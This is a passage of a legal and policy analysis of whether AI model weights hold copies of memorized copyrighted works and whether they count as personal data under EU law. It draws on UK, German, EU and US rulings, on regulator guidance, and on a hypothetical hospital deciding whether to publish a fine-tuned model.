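On November 4, 2025, in Getty's case against Stability AI, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, such as a file of weights, but held that an infringing copy must be a copy. By the same reasoning, a review written using an illegal photocopy of a novel isn't an infringing copy, because it isn't a copy of the novel. She described the weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes her finding that they "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Getty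 won only a limited claim about trademarks in some outputs, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

That finding is too broad as a general description of Stable Diffusion. Researchers recovered a recognizable training photograph of Ann Graham Lotz from one version, and Majhi and Bagchi certified 36 memorized images in their tests. But these results don't show that the weights contain any of the Getty photographs in the lawsuit, and most training images probably can't be recovered. To show that the weights contained its photographs, Getty would have needed to prompt the model for particular ones and compare the results with those for similar pictures outside the training data.

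### How far the two rulings conflict

The London court looked at the form in which the model holds information and found only weights, while the Munich court asked whether the work could be reproduced from a model's weights. But the two courts also faced different disputes about evidence. In Munich, GEMA produced lyrics that the model had output, whereas in London, Getty argued that it didn't need to show a stored copy at all.

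The London judgment is less helpful to distributors than the result suggests. According to Managing IP's sponsored article *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, importing a model trained abroad is not secondary infringement if its weights store no copy of the relevant work. If a publisher could extract almost a whole novel from a model, as Cooper and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 70B, it could accept the judge's rule that an infringing copy must be a copy and argue that the model is one. The publisher would still have to persuade a court that the form of storage doesn't matter, and prove that the distributor knew or had reason to believe that the weights were an infringing copy.

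Getty's appeal could change the rule. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025), in *Press Gazette*, quotes her view that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

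If Getty wins its appeal, a model could be an infringing copy even if it has memorized nothing, and its developer could not use extraction tests as a defense. A court would then have to decide whether training the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* notes that the judge did not rule on that question because Getty had withdrawn the training claim.

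### The first case at the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union may eventually decide for the whole EU whether a model contains a copy, but its first case on generative AI probably won't settle the question. In that case, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether training on news articles infringes publishers' rights and whether the chatbot's answers do. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026.

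The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) explains that the Advocate General considers the training questions hypothetical and inadmissible. His reasons are that there is no evidence Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that the publishers' right covers "online use" of a press publication, which doesn't include training. He adds that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. The Munich court distinguished between training on a work and memorizing it, and his statement doesn't by itself settle whether the exception covers a model that has memorized one.

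*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) has a separate part on "the trained model in itself" within its analysis of training. The heading above that part states that training involves acts of reproduction. The finished weights may still not contain a copy, because developers copy works onto their own machines before training begins. Szpunar says he will sometimes give only a provisional view on hypothetical matters and may refine it in later cases. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who are still deliberating. If they follow his advice on admissibility, they won't rule in this case on whether weights can be copies. OpenAI's appeal in Munich could bring the question back to them.

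Szpunar does want the court to answer the questions about retrieval. Gemini can fetch an article from the web while answering a user and base its answer on the text. The answer is free to use the article's facts, but Szpunar says it may infringe if it recognizably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that the reader no longer needs the original. He says getting around a paywall to fetch the article may also infringe.

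A chatbot that has just fetched an article can repeat it perfectly without having any of it in its weights, so an auditor has to turn off web access before treating a match as evidence of memorization. The example Like Company gave shows neither memorization nor close copying. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an unknown user asked Gemini to summarize an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's answer described a pool 25 meters long, which the article never mentioned. Szpunar thought the example didn't appear to meet his test for infringement.

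### Must the work be easy to extract?

Lemley and Cooper (2026) write in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorized. They count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, courts dismissed claims that a model is automatically a derivative work, meaning an adaptation such as a translation, of everything in its training data. Those dismissals leave open whether a model contains a copy of a particular work.

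The better-known US rulings are about copies made for training. In 2025, courts ruled that this copying was fair use in the cases against Anthropic and Meta, though in Meta's case partly because the plaintiffs had too little evidence of market harm. Another court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to train a competing research service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld that ruling in September 2026. None of these decisions establishes whether it is lawful to publish a model that has memorized a book.

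US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work fits this definition.

Lemley and Cooper find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful, because courts haven't had to consider stored information that might or might not produce the work before. They expect courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Cooper co-wrote both articles. The two don't directly contradict each other, since the second is mainly a prediction about courts. Lemley discloses that he formerly represented defendants in some of the cases and had no clients as of July 2026.

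The measurements of Llama 3.1 70B show where the two approaches would probably differ:

| Book | What it takes to recover the text | Copy if memorized? | Copy only if easy to extract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Six tokens and about 100 lines of code for almost the whole book | Yes | Yes |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | Up to 100,000 tries per passage for 12.3% of the book | Yes | Probably not |
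| *Beloved* | Prompts of 800 tokens from the book to cover nearly 80% | Yes | Probably not |
| *Sandman Slim* | Less than 0.4% of the book covered by the standard test | Probably not | No |

Under either approach, Richard Kadrey would probably lose a claim that Llama contains a copy of *Sandman Slim*, while J. K. Rowling's publisher would have a strong claim against the same model. A court therefore can't decide for all authors at once whether a model "contains copies."

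The functional approach also does not specify who must be able to extract the text. *Beloved* is fairly easy to extract, but only for someone who already has the novel. A test with long prompts from the book is good evidence of whether the weights encode it, but to decide whether the model can replace the book, courts should ask what a reader without the book could recover.

The approaches also differ on output filters. If OpenAI blocks song lyrics before they reach users, a court applying a functional test might find no copy in the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann would still count the weights as a copy, and the Munich court would too, based on its reasoning about parameters.

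### What this means for publishing weights

Anyone who publishes a model's weights gives up the main ways of complying with a ruling like the one against OpenAI. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a company might need output filters, licenses or retraining for later versions. A company that serves the model itself can add a filter the same day, but people who download an open-weight model can remove the filter, and retraining doesn't replace the copies they already have.

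Liability may also depend on where the weights are stored. In Suno's case, the Munich court found copies in models held on German servers. By the same reasoning, a German website that hosts a model could be storing copies of the works the model has memorized. In the UK, Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Getty's argument concerns only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion. Users of the web version send prompts to servers abroad, and no weights enter the country. A win for Getty could expose companies that publish weights to liability, while largely sparing competitors that offer similar models through foreign web services.

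The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the Munich court held that these summaries don't replace permission from copyright owners.

Before releasing weights, a developer should test for individual works that many websites have probably copied, especially famous books and song lyrics. If the model reproduces one from a short prompt, the safest course is to get a license or retrain without the extra copies, since unlearning may suppress the text without removing it.

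Testing a model for memorization has a legal drawback in the UK, where secondary infringement depends on what the distributor knew or had reason to believe. A developer who finds a memorized novel and releases the model anyway will struggle to claim they didn't know. But skipping the test offers little lasting protection, because anyone who downloads the weights can run it and send the developer the results.

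## European regulators on whether weights are personal data

Whether a model's weights are personal data under EU law depends on whether someone could use them to learn something about a particular person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. To decide whether a person is identifiable, regulators consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organization holding the data or by anyone else, taking into account cost, time and available technology. If no such means would identify anyone, the information is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

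If weights are personal data, anyone who stores or shares them needs a legal basis, must keep them secure, and must respond to people who want to see, correct or erase their data. If weights are anonymous, these duties apply only to training and to any personal data in the model's inputs and outputs.

### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, the data protection authority of a German city-state, concludes in its *Discussion Paper* (2024) that "no personal data is stored in LLMs", or large language models. A tokenizer cuts the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The Commissioner argues that none of these fragments refers to anyone, and that training only adjusts how likely one fragment is to follow another. It contrasts these fragments with vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated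 as personal data because they point to a particular car and so to its owner.

On this view, a company can store a language model on its server without any GDPR duties, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. People can ask the company to erase a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not anything in the model.

The token argument fails because a model can reproduce text that it received as fragments of words. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from six tokens. The order of the fragments identifies a person, and the weights can determine that order. The Commissioner is right that nobody can fully reconstruct the training set from a model, but recovering one patient's record would be enough to harm that patient.

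The Commissioner's other argument is that extraction takes disproportionate effort and may be illegal in Germany. The Commissioner says an attacker needs expertise, as well as the training data to tell a real record from an invented one. The Commissioner discounts the $200 attack on ChatGPT because the $200 covers only the queries, not staff time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. This is a better argument, since a chatbot can easily make up a convincing address. But it applies more to hosted chatbots than to open weights. Someone with the weights has no safeguards to get past, and can sometimes check a result without the training data, for example by calling a phone number.

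Other authorities and scholars disagree with Hamburg's regulator. Baden-Württemberg's regulator considers that the numbers in an AI system may identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) argues that a model typically falls under data protection law even if it memorizes only a little personal data.

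### The European Data Protection Board's test

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, said that models are not always anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator requested, explains that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read.

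A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone extracts personal data directly from it is "insignificant" for any person whose data the developer used. The likelihood that queries produce such data, whether or not the user intended it, must also be insignificant. Some models can't meet this standard, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", but a developer can't rely on the average risk. If a model trained on 228,508 patients, as in the health-record audit, exposed 20 of them, the average risk would be below one in 10,000, yet the model would fail the test because of those 20.

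The developer has to supply the evidence. The EDPB lists what regulators may examine, and no single item is decisive.

| Evidence | What a regulator may examine |
|---|---|
| Data selection | Whether the developer excluded unsuitable sources, considered anonymous or pseudonymized data, and filtered out irrelevant personal data |
| Training method | Steps against overfitting and privacy techniques such as differential privacy |
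| Output controls | Measures that make queries less likely to produce personal data |
| Design checks | Code reviews and audits of whether the developer built the model as planned |
| Attack tests | The number, frequency and quality of tests for membership inference, regurgitation, reconstruction and similar attacks |
| Documentation | Risk assessments, the data protection officer's advice, the ratio of training data to parameters, and who ran which tests, when and how |

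The ratio of data to parameters is weak evidence about individual items, since Llama 3.1 70B memorized whole novels despite a very high ratio. Attack tests are much stronger evidence, but the EDPB warns that passing them shows only resistance to those attacks. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it can find on that ground that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

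The EDPB also disagrees with Hamburg about unlawfully trained models. If personal data remain in such a model, the EDPB says a company that adopts it should first check how the developer obtained the data. But if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use.

### The French procedure

France's regulator, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure. It first published the guidance in July 2025, according to Bouguettaya, in *France*, and the English version is the CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A developer starts by looking for warning signs:

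- names, faces or exact birth dates in the training data;
- rare or duplicated records;
- many parameters for the amount of data;
- overfitting, or no formal privacy protection in training;
- fine-tuning on personal data;
- successful attacks on similar models.

A single sign can be enough to require attack tests, and finding no signs doesn't prove the model is anonymous. In one of the CNIL's examples, a network learns to recognize household appliances from electricity use. If few homes in the training data own a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes than about homes outside the data with the same appliance, which could reveal whose data it was trained on.

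The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. It gives the example of a hospital that takes a model pretrained on public text and fine-tunes it on pseudonymized medical reports. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. If the hospital stops testing there, it must protect the model as if simple prompts could also extract the reports. It can instead try harder attacks to measure the risk to the reports separately.

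Many organizations lack the expertise to run these attacks, and the published code often needs a lot of work before companies can use it. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project to build a common software library, at least partly open source, for privacy tests. The CNIL's partners are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation experts at PEReN, and the research project IPoP. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI) : Test de la librairie PANAME* (March 2026) invited organizations to try the library.

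### Proposals in 2026

The position of Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, is closer to the EDPB's than to Hamburg's. BfDI (2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information word for word, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* quotes its view that complete anonymization of models is "generally not reliably possible".

The BfDI also asked companies, researchers and public bodies for their views. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), written by two BfDI officials, summarizes the 30 responses. A sixth of respondents said language models are never anonymous, a sixth said they always are, and the rest said it depends on the risk. To handle requests for access, correction or erasure, 76% favored measures outside the model, such as output filters, and only 4% considered unlearning usable. More than half of the responses came from businesses, so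 they mainly show what companies find practical.

In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidance under which the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) traces this approach to a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. The draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), gives the example of a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts don't identify anyone by themselves, and whether they are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could do with them.

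In another example, the court assessed a press release from the perspective of investigative journalists because they were among its intended readers. By the same reasoning, a regulator should judge published weights by what skilled extraction researchers can do, since those researchers can download the weights. The draft guidelines aren't final. The public consultation ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

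The legal definition of personal data could also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data shouldn't necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this change in October 2026 in favor of keeping the existing definition. The EU's data protection supervisor had warned that the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The European Parliament still had to agree on its position before negotiations could begin. Even the Commission's wording might have made little difference to open weights, because some people who download them can run extraction attacks.

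### A hospital that wants to publish its model

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight language model on 50,000 clinical notes and wants to publish the weights. It first has to consider the original model, because if that model memorized personal data from the web, the fine-tuned version probably still contains some of it. In that case, the hospital can't call the weights anonymous, even if its own notes are safe.

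For its own notes, the hospital would have to show that it had done more than remove names. It should also have removed duplicates and repeated identifiers, dealt with unusual cases, and limited each patient's influence on the weights, preferably with differential privacy applied to all of a patient's notes together.

Then it would have to attack the finished weights as an outsider could, with long prompts, comparisons with the original model and further training. It should report the results for the most exposed patients as well as the average. Some attackers will already know part of a record. For example, a former spouse could use the date and place of an operation to prompt the model for the rest of the note.

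If the hospital can't show that the risk is insignificant, it should treat publishing the weights as publishing health data, which the GDPR prohibits with a few exceptions. A hospital that trained on real notes without differential privacy would struggle to show this. It could instead fine-tune on synthetic notes, which the Hamburg Commissioner recommends where they are suitable, though software trained on real notes to generate them may have copied some of the real ones. It could also limit access to the weights to researchers who sign an agreement, as PhysioNet requires for models derived from its records.

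The hospital has less to prove if it keeps the weights and offers only a hosted service. The CNIL accepts that using such a service can fall outside the GDPR even when the model behind it isn't anonymous. The hospital must ensure that users can't obtain the model, and it can restrict access, alter outputs and watch for attacks. It must always test the service by attacking it. Contracts that forbid misuse can support these measures but can't replace them. The hospital still has to protect the weights on its own server as personal data, although Hamburg's data protection authority would disagree.

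### Erasure after release

A hosted service only has to resist attacks while it runs, but published weights also have to resist attacks that nobody has invented yet. Meta released its first Llama models in 2023, two years before researchers introduced the method that Cooper and colleagues used to test them on books. Medical records can stay sensitive for a patient's whole life, so even a thorough test today covers only a small part of the time they need protection.

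If someone finds a new way to extract notes from a hosted model, the hospital can shut the service down. Under the CNIL's guidance, it should investigate who has used the vulnerability. If there was a data breach that may put people at risk, it should notify the regulator within 72 hours, and it must also inform the patients if the risk to them is high. The CNIL may require the hospital to retrain or withdraw the model. The hospital isn't necessarily at fault if its original analysis was sound and nobody could have foreseen the attack. If the weights were published, the hospital has to take the same steps, but people who already have copies can keep extracting notes and can run the model without any output filter.

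Erasure requests lead to the same problem. Suppose that a year after the model's release, a patient asks the hospital to erase their notes. With a hosted service, the hospital can block outputs about the patient immediately, delete the notes from the training data, and later replace the model with a retrained one.

If the hospital has published the weights, the GDPR requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others processing the data of the request. But the hospital probably doesn't know who they are, and it can't delete their copies. If it publishes a corrected model, someone can compare the two versions to find what the hospital removed.

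The hospital may not be able to tell whether the model contains anything the request covers. *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* reports the CNIL's position that developers can't currently identify a person in a model's parameters without additional information. The hospital should therefore keep its training records so it can at least test the model on that patient's notes.

### The case for open models

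Treating every release of weights as a disclosure would go too far, because even Llama 3.1 70B had memorized little of most books. A blanket rule would also treat a model trained with strong privacy protection the same as one that outputs people's addresses. And a student who downloaded a model would have legal duties toward millions of people they had no way to identify.

Open weights also let outsiders find problems that a developer missed or didn't report. Both the book measurements and the relearning tests for hazardous knowledge depended on access to the weights, but nobody outside OpenAI could check how much of *Sorcerer's Stone* is in GPT-4.1's weights. If a strict rule drove developers to offer only hosted services, their models might memorize just as much, and outsiders would have more trouble detecting it.

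Open models can protect privacy too. A clinic that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to send its patients' details to an outside company.

These are good reasons to allow the release of models trained on public text. Much of the personal data in that text is already online, although a model may preserve a page its author has since deleted. The reasons are much weaker for a model fine-tuned on patient notes. A hospital can give auditors the weights under an agreement and let another clinic run the model on its own machines under similar terms. This provides most of the benefit of public release without letting anyone keep a permanent copy.
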